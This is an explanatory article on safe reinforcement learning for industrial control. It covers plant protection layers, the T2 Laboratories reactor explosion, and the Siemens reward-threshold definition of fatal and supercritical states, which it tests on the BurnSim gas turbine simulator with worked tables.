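# Safe reinforcement learning in industrial control: fatal states defined by reward thresholds

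## Background: plant limits and controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. Each action receives a numerical score, and a learning program adjusts the controller's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have tried the method on chemical reactors, distillation columns, gas turbines and the cooling of buildings, partly because it can work without a complete mathematical model of the plant. But a controller that learns by trial and error on a real reactor can burst it. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this danger. In industry, much of the work lies in specifying which outcomes must never happen, in a form that a learning program can use. One method, proposed at Siemens in 2008 for gas turbines, is to call a step fatal whenever its score falls below a fixed threshold. Other designers rule out certain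 temperatures or levels directly, cap the probability of a violation, or attach a large penalty to it. All of these methods are applied in plants that already have their own controllers, operators and limits.

### Set-points, controllers and operators

Suppose an operator wants a water tank with an electric heater to stay at 60°C. This target is called the set-point. A feedback controller reads the thermometer at regular intervals, subtracts the reading from the set-point, and uses the difference (the error) to adjust the heater. The usual type in industry is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds three terms. The proportional term grows with the present error. The integral term grows with the error accumulated over time, so a small persistent shortfall eventually brings more heat. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. *PID Tuning via Desired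 Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) cites surveys that found PID control in over 90% of Japanese control loops in 1989 and in 97% of regulatory loops across several American industries in 2002. Those surveys are old, but the reasons for PID's dominance still apply. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that most chemical processes run close to a steady state, where a simple linear approximation is good enough, and that PID controllers are easy to install.

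A PID controller responds to what has already happened, whereas model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of future actions. At every step, a computer picks the best sequence of actions that keeps the predictions within limits, applies only the first action, and then starts again with new measurements. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) notes that control suffers if the model represents the process poorly. According to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), most industrial installations of model predictive control keep PID controllers underneath to do the regulating.

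In a large plant, these loops commonly run on a distributed control system, a network of computers that also runs the control-room screens. Operators watch the screens, change set-points, start and stop pumps, and respond to alarms. A learning controller can enter at several levels. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that tune PID controllers, programs that take over the feedback loop, and programs that only choose set-points for the layer below. The level affects safety because a program that can only move a set-point within a fixed range has fewer ways to do harm than one that controls the valve directly.

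### The ladder of limits

An important quantity in a plant has several limits, one above another. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated plant for testing AI agents as operators. In its reactor, for example, the normal pressure is 3.0 bar, and an operator may move the set-point between 2.5 and 3.4 bar. Alarms warn the operator before the pressure reaches the protective limits. At 4.00 bar an interlock, an automatic device separate from the ordinary controller, stops the heating and fully opens the hydrogen vent and a second discharge valve. At 4.35 bar another interlock also cuts the feed to 40% and stops the plant. A real vessel has two more limits. At the first, a relief device, either a valve or a thin metal disc, opens under pressure alone and lets the contents out. The second, higher limit is the design limit, the pressure for which engineers built the vessel.

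The lower part of the ladder is there to make money. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes process control as primarily an economic matter that keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, while protective systems guard a wider set of safe operating limits. (HSE reserves "interlock" for a device that blocks a dangerous command and calls a device that reacts to a dangerous measurement a "trip". Vyas and Mercangöz use "interlock" for the second kind too.)

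Each protection layer has to cover for failures in the one below it. One fault in the simulated plant makes the pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. A controller holding that false reading at 3.0 bar would steer the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, and only an interlock with its own measurement would detect the error. Alarms depend on an operator, and HSE assumes that operators fail to take the correct action about one time in ten in a well-designed system. Interlocks can also fail, for example when the logic signals a vent to open fully but the valve is stuck.

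All of these protections also take time to work. The pressure loop in the simulated reactor took 33 minutes to settle after a set-point change, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that limits on set-points do not guarantee that the process follows a safe path. Relief devices respond faster. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* gives response times of tenths of a second to more than a second for relief valves and milliseconds for discs, but it covers only cases where pressure rises over several seconds or longer.

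### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007 the reactor exploded during the company's 175th batch, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed what happened in its final report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

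The first stage of the recipe mixed molten sodium with an organic liquid and a solvent. Operators heated the mixture to start the reaction and turned the heating off at about 300°F (149°C), after which the reaction heated itself. At about 360°F (182°C), the control system began to inject city water into a jacket around the vessel, where it boiled and carried off heat. That day the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the process operator had a colleague telephone the owners about a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the vessel burst. The Board found that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause but could not say which part had failed. The cooling system had no backup, so a faulty valve, a blocked pipe or a faulty temperature reading could each have caused the failure.

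The control system held the reactor at 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). Employees said that the rupture disc would open at 400 psig, well below the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure of 600 psig, and the original builders had designed the vessel for 1,200 psig. The disc burst too late to relieve the pressure, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases New Safety Video*.

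In laboratory tests, the sodium began to react with the solvent when the temperature passed 390°F, and this second reaction was far more violent than the intended one. The pressure in a sealed test cell rose at up to 32,000 psi per minute. At that rate, it climbs from 400 to 600 psig in under 0.4 seconds and reaches 1,200 psig about a second later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device set at 400 psig was unlikely to have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disc set at 75 psig would probably have opened during the first reaction, letting the liquids boil off and carry away heat and reactants. The Board wrote that this "could have prevented" the failure, a judgment based on test cells and calculation.

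So the relief system could no longer save the reactor, even though the pressure was still below the relief setting. A controller told only to keep the pressure at or below 400 psig would have obeyed until damage could no longer be avoided. The margin that mattered was in temperature, because T2 ran the first stage at about 350°F, 40°F below the point where the second reaction starts. A useful safety limit must therefore also rule out the states from which damage can no longer be avoided, which are called supercritical in the Siemens work on gas turbines.

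### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning describes control as a sequence of steps. The state is what the controller knows at a given moment, which in the heated tank is the temperature, and the action is the heater setting. After each step the controller receives a reward, a single number, and the tank moves to a new state. The state, action, reward and next state make up one transition. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state. Bloor and colleagues use costs to minimise instead of rewards, as control engineers tend to do. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

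Learning aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, the tank starts at 54°C, and the reward is minus the number of degrees between the tank's temperature and its set-point of 60°C. A gentle policy brings the tank to 57, 59 and then 60°C, where it stays. The rewards are −3, −1 and 0, so the return is −3 − 0.9 = −3.9. A policy that begins at full power reaches 58°C on the first step but then overshoots to 62°C and comes back through 61 to 60°C. Its rewards are −2, −2, −1 and 0, so its return is −2 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −4.61, which is lower than the gentle policy's return even though its first reward is higher.

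Reinforcement learning models a control problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the rewards and a discount factor. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, though the transition may be random. In an example from Bloor and colleagues, a high flow of coolant lowers the temperature with 90% probability and leaves it unchanged with 10%. The assumption fails if the state omits something that affects what happens next. For example, the temperature of a tank at 60°C will change differently depending on whether its heating element is cold or glowing, but a controller that measures only the tank's temperature cannot distinguish the two cases.

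Many learning methods estimate a quantity called Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Everything inside the brackets comes from one observed transition and the current estimates, so a program can improve those estimates from experience, without a model of the plant. But it has to gather that experience, and it cannot learn the value of an action that neither it nor anyone else has tried. It must therefore sometimes depart from the best policy it has found so far, which is called exploration.

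Exploration is the hard part on a real plant, partly because some damage can't be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms require ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Unlike a game, which can be restarted, a plant with a burst vessel cannot return to its earlier state under any policy. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, a simulated explorer moved over terrain where it could descend any cliff but could not climb steep ones. A standard algorithm got trapped, while theirs, which made a move only if the known map contained a guaranteed way back, uncovered all the terrain within its reach.

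They also want a controller to make informed guesses about states it hasn't visited, based on similar ones it has. Some guesswork of this kind is unavoidable, but it can go badly wrong, as it did at T2. The owner who developed the recipe ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and never went above 380°F. He saw nothing extreme in those tests because the second reaction began at 390°F.

An obvious remedy is to train the policy on a simulator before letting it adapt to the real process, as in work described by Bloor and colleagues. Much of the safety then depends on how well the simulator represents the plant. T2's laboratory reactor was a model of the plant in this sense, but it never needed cooling, while the full-size reactor did. HSE's guidance treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

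### Four ways to write "never"

The first way is for the designer to set a reward threshold τ and mark as fatal any transition whose reward falls below it. The learning program already receives the reward, so it needs no separate list of dangerous conditions. How accurate these labels are depends on how well the reward tracks damage. If the reward in the heated tank is minus the number of degrees from 60°C, a threshold of −25 marks any step that ends above 85°C as fatal. It also marks any step that ends below 35°C as fatal, even though a cold tank is harmless.

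A forbidden region is more direct. The designer sets limits on measured quantities and rules out every state beyond them, such as all states above 85°C, regardless of reward. Moldovan and Abbeel recommend the equivalent, a user-specified set of safe states, when the process is simple enough for an expert to write that set down. T2's owners were probably unaware that the second reaction existed, so they could not have written such a set.

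Random disturbances can push a process over a limit whatever the controller does. A chance constraint allows for this by requiring the state to stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen by the designer. If δ is 1% at each step and the controller acts once a minute, the constraint permits an average of about 14 minutes a day outside the limits. That may be tolerable for product purity, but hardly for vessel pressure. Some learning methods give a weaker guarantee, that the limits are met only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider typically insufficient for engineering systems.

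The fourth device, a penalty, subtracts a large number from the reward when the plant enters the forbidden region. It is the easiest to add to an existing learning program, but it only discourages entering the region. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and a risky setting improves the reward by 0.2 per step, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of damage per step. The expected penalty is 0.1 per step, which is less than the gain, so the risky setting still increases the expected reward.

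The reward threshold is easy to confuse with a different kind of rule. Moldovan and Abbeel propose, as one of three meanings of safe exploration, that the expected total reward stay above a minimum while the controller explores. Their example is a chemical plant that adjusts its process to reduce costs and must meanwhile earn enough to cover its expenses. This rule protects the plant's income, but a policy that sometimes wrecks the equipment can still satisfy it. If 99 runs in 100 earn 100 each and the last one loses 1,000 in a single disastrous step, the average is 89, which is above a minimum of 80. A reward threshold of −500 would rule that step out, though it would allow the plant to lose a little on every step until the money ran out.

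## Gas turbine simulator: a reward threshold that defines fatal states

At high power, the combustion in a gas turbine can start to vibrate. This vibration, called humming, damages the machine if it grows too strong. Turbine operators have traditionally chosen settings using tables and their own experience, according to *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014), a thesis written at Siemens. A learning controller might do better than the tables, but only by trying settings nobody has used, and some of those could wreck the turbine.

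In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues asked how a controller could gather this experience without ever causing damage. They first needed a definition of damage that a program could apply to every step it took. Their definition uses the reward alone, and everything else they say about safety builds on it.

### From fatal transitions to safe policies

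A transition is fatal if its reward falls below the threshold τ, and an action is fatal in a given state if it has a nonzero chance of producing a fatal transition.

A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. That transition may still be many steps away. The T2 reactor was in such a state once its second reaction had begun. An action is supercritical if it has some chance of leading to a supercritical state.

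A state is critical if the plant can still recover from it but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical. An action is critical if it may lead to a critical state but is neither fatal nor supercritical. A safe state is neither critical nor supercritical, and a safe action is not fatal, supercritical or critical.

These categories leave a margin between safe states and fatal ones. In a safe state, the controller can take any action, even a random one, and still be able to recover. In a critical state, one wrong action may make recovery impossible. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, so its own actions never move the system from a safe state to a critical one. From any critical state, it returns the system to a safe state in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition.

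Hans and colleagues call a problem safely explorable if at least one safe policy exists and exploration begins in a safe state. Even then, the usual exploration methods fail because they choose some actions at random and will eventually choose a fatal one.

If the plant has a finite number of states and the designer knows how it behaves, a program can find the supercritical states by working backwards. It first marks every state in which all actions are fatal. It then marks every state in which each action is either fatal or might lead to a state already marked, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. (The states left unmarked correspond to what control theorists call a viability kernel, the set of states from which a process can stay within its limits for ever.)

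Nobody knows a real plant completely enough to check every possible policy. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) therefore relaxes the definition and calls a state supercritical if no *known* policy avoids a fatal state. This definition is easier to apply, but the label then depends on what people have tried, and a state can lose it when someone finds a policy that avoids a fatal state.

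The designer chooses a reward formula and a value of τ, which together determine how states are labelled. The definitions therefore don't require labelling states by hand, although *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises them as if they did.

### The BurnSim model

Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on BurnSim, a small simulation based on a real problem in turbine control. Its state has two parts, the fuel supply f, which stands for the turbine's power, and the humming h. Fuel runs from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At each step the controller can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it or increase it by 0.05. The new humming h′ depends on the new fuel f′ and the old humming h:

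h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

The first term multiplies the humming by 2f′. At a fuel supply of 0.5 this factor is 1, so the humming stays as it is. At 0.9 the humming grows by 80% in one step, and at 0.3 it shrinks by 40%. The second term is a floor, since a burning turbine always hums a little. The reward depends only on the new state:

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

The first part rewards power. The second subtracts a penalty for humming above the floor and, because of the square, penalizes strong humming far more than mild humming. The threshold τ is −1. A turbine running steadily at a fuel supply of 0.5, with humming at its floor of 0.1, receives a reward of exactly 1 per step. At any higher constant fuel supply, the humming grows without limit.

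### A high reward beyond the point of no return

Suppose a controller starts the turbine from zero and increases the fuel at every step. The reward rises with each increase. At a fuel supply of 0.90, the humming has reached 1.76 and the reward is 3.14, more than three times the reward for steady running. The controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can. The table shows what happens as the fuel falls. Its figures are calculated from the equations above, not taken from the paper, as are the other BurnSim results in this section unless the text credits them to Hans and colleagues.

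| Cuts made | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.20 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 10.08 | −1.99 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 13.10 | −5.04 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 15.72 | −8.30 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 17.29 | −10.60 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 17.29 | −10.82 |

The fourth fuel cut produces a fatal transition, and the rewards keep falling for another four steps. The humming keeps growing during the cuts until the fuel supply is down to 0.5.

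No other sequence of actions would have saved the turbine. To stop the humming from growing, the controller must lower the fuel to 0.5, passing through every level in between. Each extra step above 0.5 multiplies the humming by more than 1, so the fastest descent gives the lowest possible humming at every level. If even that descent ends in a fatal transition, the starting state was supercritical.

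Siemens's patent on the method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), follows the same climb one step further, to a fuel supply of 0.95 and humming of 3.35. The reward on arrival is 3.21, the highest of the climb, so a controller that used only its latest reward would have no basis for cutting fuel. Even with immediate fuel cuts, the humming then rises to 59.14 and the reward drops to −138.45.

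The point of no return can be calculated for any fuel level. Setting the reward equal to τ and solving for the humming gives the most humming the threshold permits:

h = f/5 + 5√(4f² − τ)

At a fuel supply of 0.90, the threshold permits humming of up to about 10.5. As the supply falls to 0.5, the humming grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 9.8, while the permitted level drops to 7.17. The turbine can therefore recover from 0.90 only if its humming there is at most 7.17/9.8, or 0.73. The reward does not indicate damage until the humming is about 14 times that level.

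| Fuel | Lowest humming the turbine can have | Humming at which the reward reaches −1 | Point of no return, τ = −1 | Point of no return, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 7.93 | 6.52 | 4.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 8.74 | 4.18 | 2.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 9.59 | 1.99 | 1.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 10.03 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 10.48 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

As fuel rises, the humming level that triggers the threshold increases, while the highest level from which the turbine can recover decreases. At a fuel level of 0.90, this point of no return is below the lowest humming the turbine can have, so every state it can reach at that fuel level is supercritical. Even a hypothetical turbine that arrived at 0.90 with humming of only 1.0 could not avoid a fatal state. Its reward would start at 3.21 and fall to −1.65 on the sixth cut.

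### The price of a higher threshold

A cautious designer might raise τ so that milder humming also counts as fatal. Raising it from −1 to 0 lowers the point of no return from 0.73 to 0.52 at a fuel supply of 0.90, and from 1.99 to 1.42 at a fuel supply of 0.80. How much power this sacrifices depends on how the turbine earns the most reward.

Steady running can't earn more than 1 per step. A controller can earn more by varying the fuel, because the humming takes time to build up and die away. For example, it can raise the fuel from 0.25 to 0.80 in eleven steps, lower it again in eleven, and repeat. The humming peaks at 2.08 while the fuel is falling and returns to its floor before the next peak. This cycle averages 1.166 per step, which matches to three decimal places the average that Hans and colleagues give for the optimal policy.

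At τ = −1, every state in the cycle is safe. The top of the cycle, at 0.80, is the closest to being unsafe. If the controller increased the fuel there by mistake, the turbine would reach 0.85 with humming of 0.98 and could still recover.

At τ = 0, a policy cannot recover from the same mistake, so the state at the top of the cycle becomes critical and a safe policy may not enter it. This rules out the cycle, even though its lowest reward is 0.25 and it never produces a fatal transition. A safe policy must turn back at 0.75 instead. One cycle that does this runs between 0.30 and 0.75, with two steps at the bottom, and has an average reward of 1.12. Turning back earlier therefore lowers the average reward by less than 4%.

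The threshold τ can be somewhat stricter without any loss of power. The lowest reward on the way down from 0.85 is −0.23, so any threshold up to about −0.24 keeps the optimal cycle entirely within safe states. Raising τ from −1 to −0.24 would cut the humming permitted at half fuel from 7.17 to 5.67. BurnSim's designers may have had no reason to look for such a value, but it would be worth finding on a real turbine, because nobody knows exactly how much humming the metal can take.

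Above zero, the price changes in kind.

| Threshold τ | Fuel levels with safe states | Fuel levels where every reachable state is supercritical |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.90 and above |
| 0 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.85 and above |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.30 and below, 0.85 and above |
| above 1 | none | all |

At τ = 0.5, a turbine with a fuel supply of 0.35 and minimal humming counts as damaged because its reward is only 0.49. A turbine with a fuel supply of 0.30 is supercritical because no single step can raise its reward to 0.5. Any τ above 0.01 also makes it impossible to start the turbine, because the first step up from zero fuel gives a reward of only 0.01.

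If τ is above 1, the controller has to keep the fuel above 0.5 at every step to earn enough reward. The humming then grows until it causes a fatal transition, so every state is supercritical. No safe policy exists, and the problem fails the first condition for safe exploration. A designer who kept raising τ to make the system safer would eventually set a threshold that no controller could keep meeting.

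### Damage and earnings in one number

These failures all occur because the reward combines the turbine's performance with a penalty for humming, so a low value can come from either. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) criticise the 2008 definition for joining the concepts of risk and reward in this way.

The mixture also makes the threshold too lenient at high power. At τ = −1, the permitted humming is 5 at zero fuel, 7.17 at half fuel and about 10.5 at a fuel supply of 0.90. High earnings offset strong vibration in the reward, but they don't make the combustion chamber any stronger. If inspections showed that damage begins at a humming level of 7, the designer would have to set τ to about 1.38 to enforce that limit at a fuel supply of 0.90, and no state would then count as safe.

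Much of this leniency has no effect in BurnSim, but only because humming there happens to keep growing as the turbine reduces fuel. A turbine that avoids supercritical states must always be able to get down to half fuel with humming of at most 7.17, so its humming never exceeds 7.17 on the way and the lenient limits at high fuel never apply. In a plant that could hold high output indefinitely, or stop the vibration at once, a controller could run right up to the lenient limit.

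A change in prices would also move the limit. If electricity became twice as valuable, an engineer might double the first part of the reward, from 4f′² to 8f′². With τ still at −1, the permitted humming at half fuel would rise from 7.17 to 8.76. Nobody would have decided to let the turbine shake harder, and the person who updated the price might not know it affected the damage limit.

One remedy is to keep several safety limits separate from the quantity that the program tries to improve. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) takes this approach in robotics, where it reports the same difficulty with an earlier algorithm that also defined safety by performance. An aggressive controller can perform well by following its target closely, yet still overshoot and demand more than the motors should give.

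*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) also uses a threshold, but applies it to a safety measurement separate from the reward. The program may enter a new state only if three conditions hold: the measurement there is above the threshold with high probability, the program can reach the state through safe ones, and it can return from there to states it already knows to be safe. The third condition serves the same purpose as the ban on supercritical states. The program has to estimate the safety measurement as it explores, but it knows in advance where each action leads. For a turbine the situation is nearly the reverse, since engineers can measure vibration directly but can't predict exactly how it will respond to the fuel.

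A separate limit on humming would be simple to set in BurnSim. If any humming above 7 counted as fatal, whatever the reward, the point of no return at a fuel supply of 0.80 would be 1.94, close to the 1.99 given by τ = −1. The region at high power would hardly change, start-up would remain possible, and the limit would no longer depend on the price of electricity. Most later work keeps safety limits separate from the reward. A survey of safety constraint formulations by Wachi, Shen and Sui describes maximising the reward subject to separate safety constraints as a prevalent approach.

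García and Fernández define risk without using rewards or limits. Their program stores the states it has visited and treats any state too far from all of them as risky. When it reaches one, a trusted controller takes over. This method doesn't require knowing what damage looks like, but in BurnSim it could act too late. A turbine that had only run up to 0.85 would reach its first unfamiliar state at 0.90, when nothing could save it. García and Fernández acknowledge that their program would often lead to damage if the familiar region ended exactly where the damage began.

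### What the definition has in its favour

With a reward threshold, the designer chooses one number instead of listing every dangerous combination of temperature, pressure and vibration, which would take a long time for a complicated machine. The records that the learning program uses to improve its policy also show which transitions were fatal.

Defining fatal states by a reward threshold is most convincing when the reward already measures the damage. In the turbine control system that Hans describes, a program calculates the reward from the desired power output, the emissions and the combustion vibrations, so engineers have already decided how bad a given amount of vibration is compared with a loss of power. A reward based on the desired output may also avoid some of the false alarms in BurnSim, because a turbine running at low power on request would be doing its job. But the reward would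 still combine emissions with vibration, so poor emissions and moderate vibration could add up to a fatal reward even when neither harmed the machine.

In the patent, Hans and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that rewards below the threshold generally indicate damage *or* incorrect operation. On that reading, the threshold correctly labels a turbine that produces too little power, since it is operating badly. But the two kinds of failure call for different responses. An operator can tolerate an hour of low output, whereas a cracked combustion chamber may take the turbine out of service for much longer. A program that treats both as forbidden will miss useful experience by avoiding harmless drops in output.

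Siemens's threshold of −1 avoids this problem in BurnSim because the power term can't be negative. With no humming above the floor, the lowest possible reward is 0, at zero fuel. Any reward below 0 therefore involves excess humming, so a negative threshold never marks a quiet turbine as damaged. For other plants, a designer can work out the lowest reward that harmless operation could produce, including start-up and shutdown, and check that τ lies below it. If damage can occur at a higher reward than that, no value of τ will separate damaging from harmless operation, and the plant needs a separate limit.

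### Certainty and imperfect knowledge

Even if the reward measured damage perfectly, the definitions would still treat any action with a positive probability of a fatal transition as fatal. This causes no difficulty in BurnSim, which has no randomness, so each action either leads to damage or doesn't. But real combustion fluctuates. If an engineer added a random disturbance to the humming, and very large disturbances were extremely rare but possible, every action would be fatal and every state supercritical. No policy would then count as safe, even though the turbine would be no more dangerous in practice than before.

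Moldovan and Abbeel make a similar point about requiring a guaranteed way back. They argue that most environments have a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system, so requiring certainty rules out too much. They let the user choose the required probability that the controller can return home.

They also object that the 2008 method judges safety by the best available estimate of how the plant behaves and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. Averaging can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose a relief valve either opens on every command or is permanently stuck, and an engineer considers both equally likely. In the averaged model, the valve opens on half of all commands, so a controller that keeps sending the command is almost certain to open it eventually. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the valve will never open, so a controller that relied on the average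 would classify a state as recoverable when the chance of recovery was at most 50%.

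## Learning without crossing the threshold: the simulator and Siemens turbines in service

A controller on a real turbine has no complete model, so it cannot work backwards from damage to find the supercritical states. It has to assess each new action before taking it, using the data collected so far. In 2008 Hans and colleagues combined a safety function, which estimates the worst reward that would follow an untried action, with a backup policy, a cautious controller that then brings the turbine back to familiar states. Together they allow the main controller to try one new action at a time.

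### The lowest reward on the way back

Since nobody can check every possible policy, the safety function uses only one, the backup policy. It estimates the lowest reward at any step if the controller took a given action and then followed the backup policy. If the estimate is at least τ, the controller may take the action. Otherwise, the controller marks the action as unsafe and lets the backup policy take over.

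The controller builds up this function while it explores. Whenever it tries an action and retreats, it records the state, the action and the lowest reward along the way. To judge an untried action, a program fits a curved (quadratic) surface to similar records and uses that surface to make its estimate. The patent by Hans and colleagues gives the ten closest records as the default.

The table shows the exact values, calculated from BurnSim's equations, that such a function would have to estimate. The turbine climbs to each fuel level with as little humming as possible. The backup policy then lowers the fuel to 0.40, either at once or after waiting one step.

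| Fuel level reached | Lowest reward if the backup policy cuts fuel at once | Lowest reward if it waits one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.85 | −0.23 | −2.62 |
| 0.90 | −10.82 | −37.51 |

With τ at −1 and a backup policy that acts promptly, the controller may climb to 0.85 but not to 0.90. This test is looser than the definition of a safe action, because 0.85 is a critical state, where one more increase would make damage unavoidable. The controller may still go there because the backup policy then takes over and cuts the fuel.

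A single wasted step lowers the minimum reward from −0.23 to −2.62. The value 0.85 then no longer counts as safe, and the controller would have to turn back at 0.80, even though the turbine is the same.

An exact safety function would never approve a supercritical action, even with a poor backup policy, because if no policy can recover from a state, the backup policy can't either. A poor backup policy only makes the controller more cautious than it needs to be, but errors in the safety estimates can lead it to approve a supercritical action.

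### Finding a backup policy

An existing plant often has an ordinary controller, which can serve as the backup policy if it acts safely. For BurnSim, Hans and colleagues wrote a simple backup policy by hand that raises the fuel if the level is 0.40 or less and lowers it otherwise. The turbine ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.45, where the humming shrinks by 10 to 20% per step until it reaches its minimum.

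If no such controller exists, a program has to learn one from records of the plant. Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce an unsafe one because it maximises the sum of rewards. Suppose one plan brings rewards of 3, 3 and −0.9, and another brings 1, 1 and 1. The first plan has the higher sum, 5.1 against 3, but it comes within 0.1 of the threshold, and a small error in the records could hide a fatal transition. Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation so that its solution maximises the lowest reward to come:

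Qmin(s, a) = lowest, over the possible next states s′, of min[ r, max Qmin(s′, a′) ]

Unlike the ordinary equation, this one takes the worst of the states that might come next instead of averaging over them, and keeps the lower of the reward and the value of what comes after instead of adding the two. In the example, the plan with the higher sum now has a value of −0.9 and the steady plan has a value of 1. The equation has no discount factor because there is no infinite sum to keep finite.

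A program solves the equation by giving every state and action a starting value and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Minus infinity everywhere would satisfy the equation but be useless, according to the patent. The program therefore starts from plus infinity, and the first pass replaces these values with observed rewards.

Hans and colleagues also write in the patent that maximising the lowest reward ensures a rapid return to known, safe states. BurnSim's equations provide a counterexample. Suppose the turbine is at half fuel with humming of 2, twenty times the floor. Holding the fuel there keeps the humming at 2 and gives a reward of 0.86 at every step. Lowering the fuel would quieten the turbine, but the first step down gives a reward of only 0.69. The exact solution therefore holds the fuel at 0.5 and leaves the humming at 2 indefinitely. This does no damage, but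 the next climb would start with more humming and have less room before the point of no return. The hand-written policy avoids the problem by aiming below half fuel.

### Exploring outward from a safe start

Even with both components, Hans and colleagues advise against exploring the states freely. Their controller works outward in levels. It first follows the backup policy until the turbine settles, and assigns level 0 to every state on the way. When an exploratory action leads to a new state, that state gets the next level up. New states on the way back under the backup policy keep the level of the state before them, since following that policy should not make the turbine less safe.

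The controller tries every permitted action in every state of one level before it starts on the next. By the time it has to evaluate a riskier action, it has many records from nearby states.

This scheme requires the controller to return deliberately to states where it still has actions to try. One version builds a map with states as points and actions as arrows, and searches it for the shortest route. The map works only if an action always has the same result, and according to the patent it is practical only up to a few thousand states. The other groups similar states into clusters and treats each journey as a small learning problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target cluster and 0 otherwise.

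### A given backup policy against a learned one

Hans and colleagues tested the method twice in BurnSim, once with the hand-written backup policy and the map. To keep the map small, they rounded the humming to the nearest 0.02 after every step. The rounding changed the simulated turbine itself and, according to the patent, would not be possible with a real one.

The other run used clusters, which left the turbine unchanged, and a learned backup policy. A "teacher" operated the turbine for 324 transitions, and the program learned the backup policy from them using the altered Bellman equation.

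Neither run produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that a controller could explore safely. The run with the learned policy covered less of it and took more steps, about 98,000 compared with 52,000. At one step a minute, exploring a real turbine would take 68 days instead of 36.

The explored area shrank because the teacher's record had gaps. In many states the teacher had taken only one action, and it was not the best one. As a precaution, the program gave every untried action a value of minus infinity so that the backup policy could never choose it. The learned backup policy therefore repeated the teacher's choices and reduced the humming more slowly than the hand-written policy. Rewards on the way back were lower as a result, so the safety function ruled out actions earlier, as it would for the policy in the table that waits one step.

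The two runs also differed in how the controller navigated the state space, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the backup policy. The patent attributes part of the extra exploration time to the clusters, which group states that behave differently.

Hans and colleagues then used two methods to compute a policy for normal operation from the records of each run. Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation for the recorded states and treats any other state like its nearest recorded neighbour. Neural fitted Q-iteration trains a neural network to estimate Q, which lets it generalise more smoothly between records. The table gives the average reward of each resulting policy. The optimal average reward is 1.166.

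| Backup policy used while exploring | Average reward with dynamic programming | Average reward with neural fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Learned from the teacher | 1.132 | 1.166 |

The smaller explored area therefore reduced the average reward by at most 3%, and not at all with the neural network. The loss was small partly because the optimal cycle in BurnSim turns back at 0.80, and the learned backup policy still let the controller explore the whole region that the cycle passes through. In a plant whose most profitable states lie closer to the limit, a slow backup policy could prevent the controller from reaching them.

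### Questions left open in 2008

Hans and colleagues named random dynamics, states with many dimensions and errors in the safety function as subjects for further work. Each could undermine the method on a real turbine.

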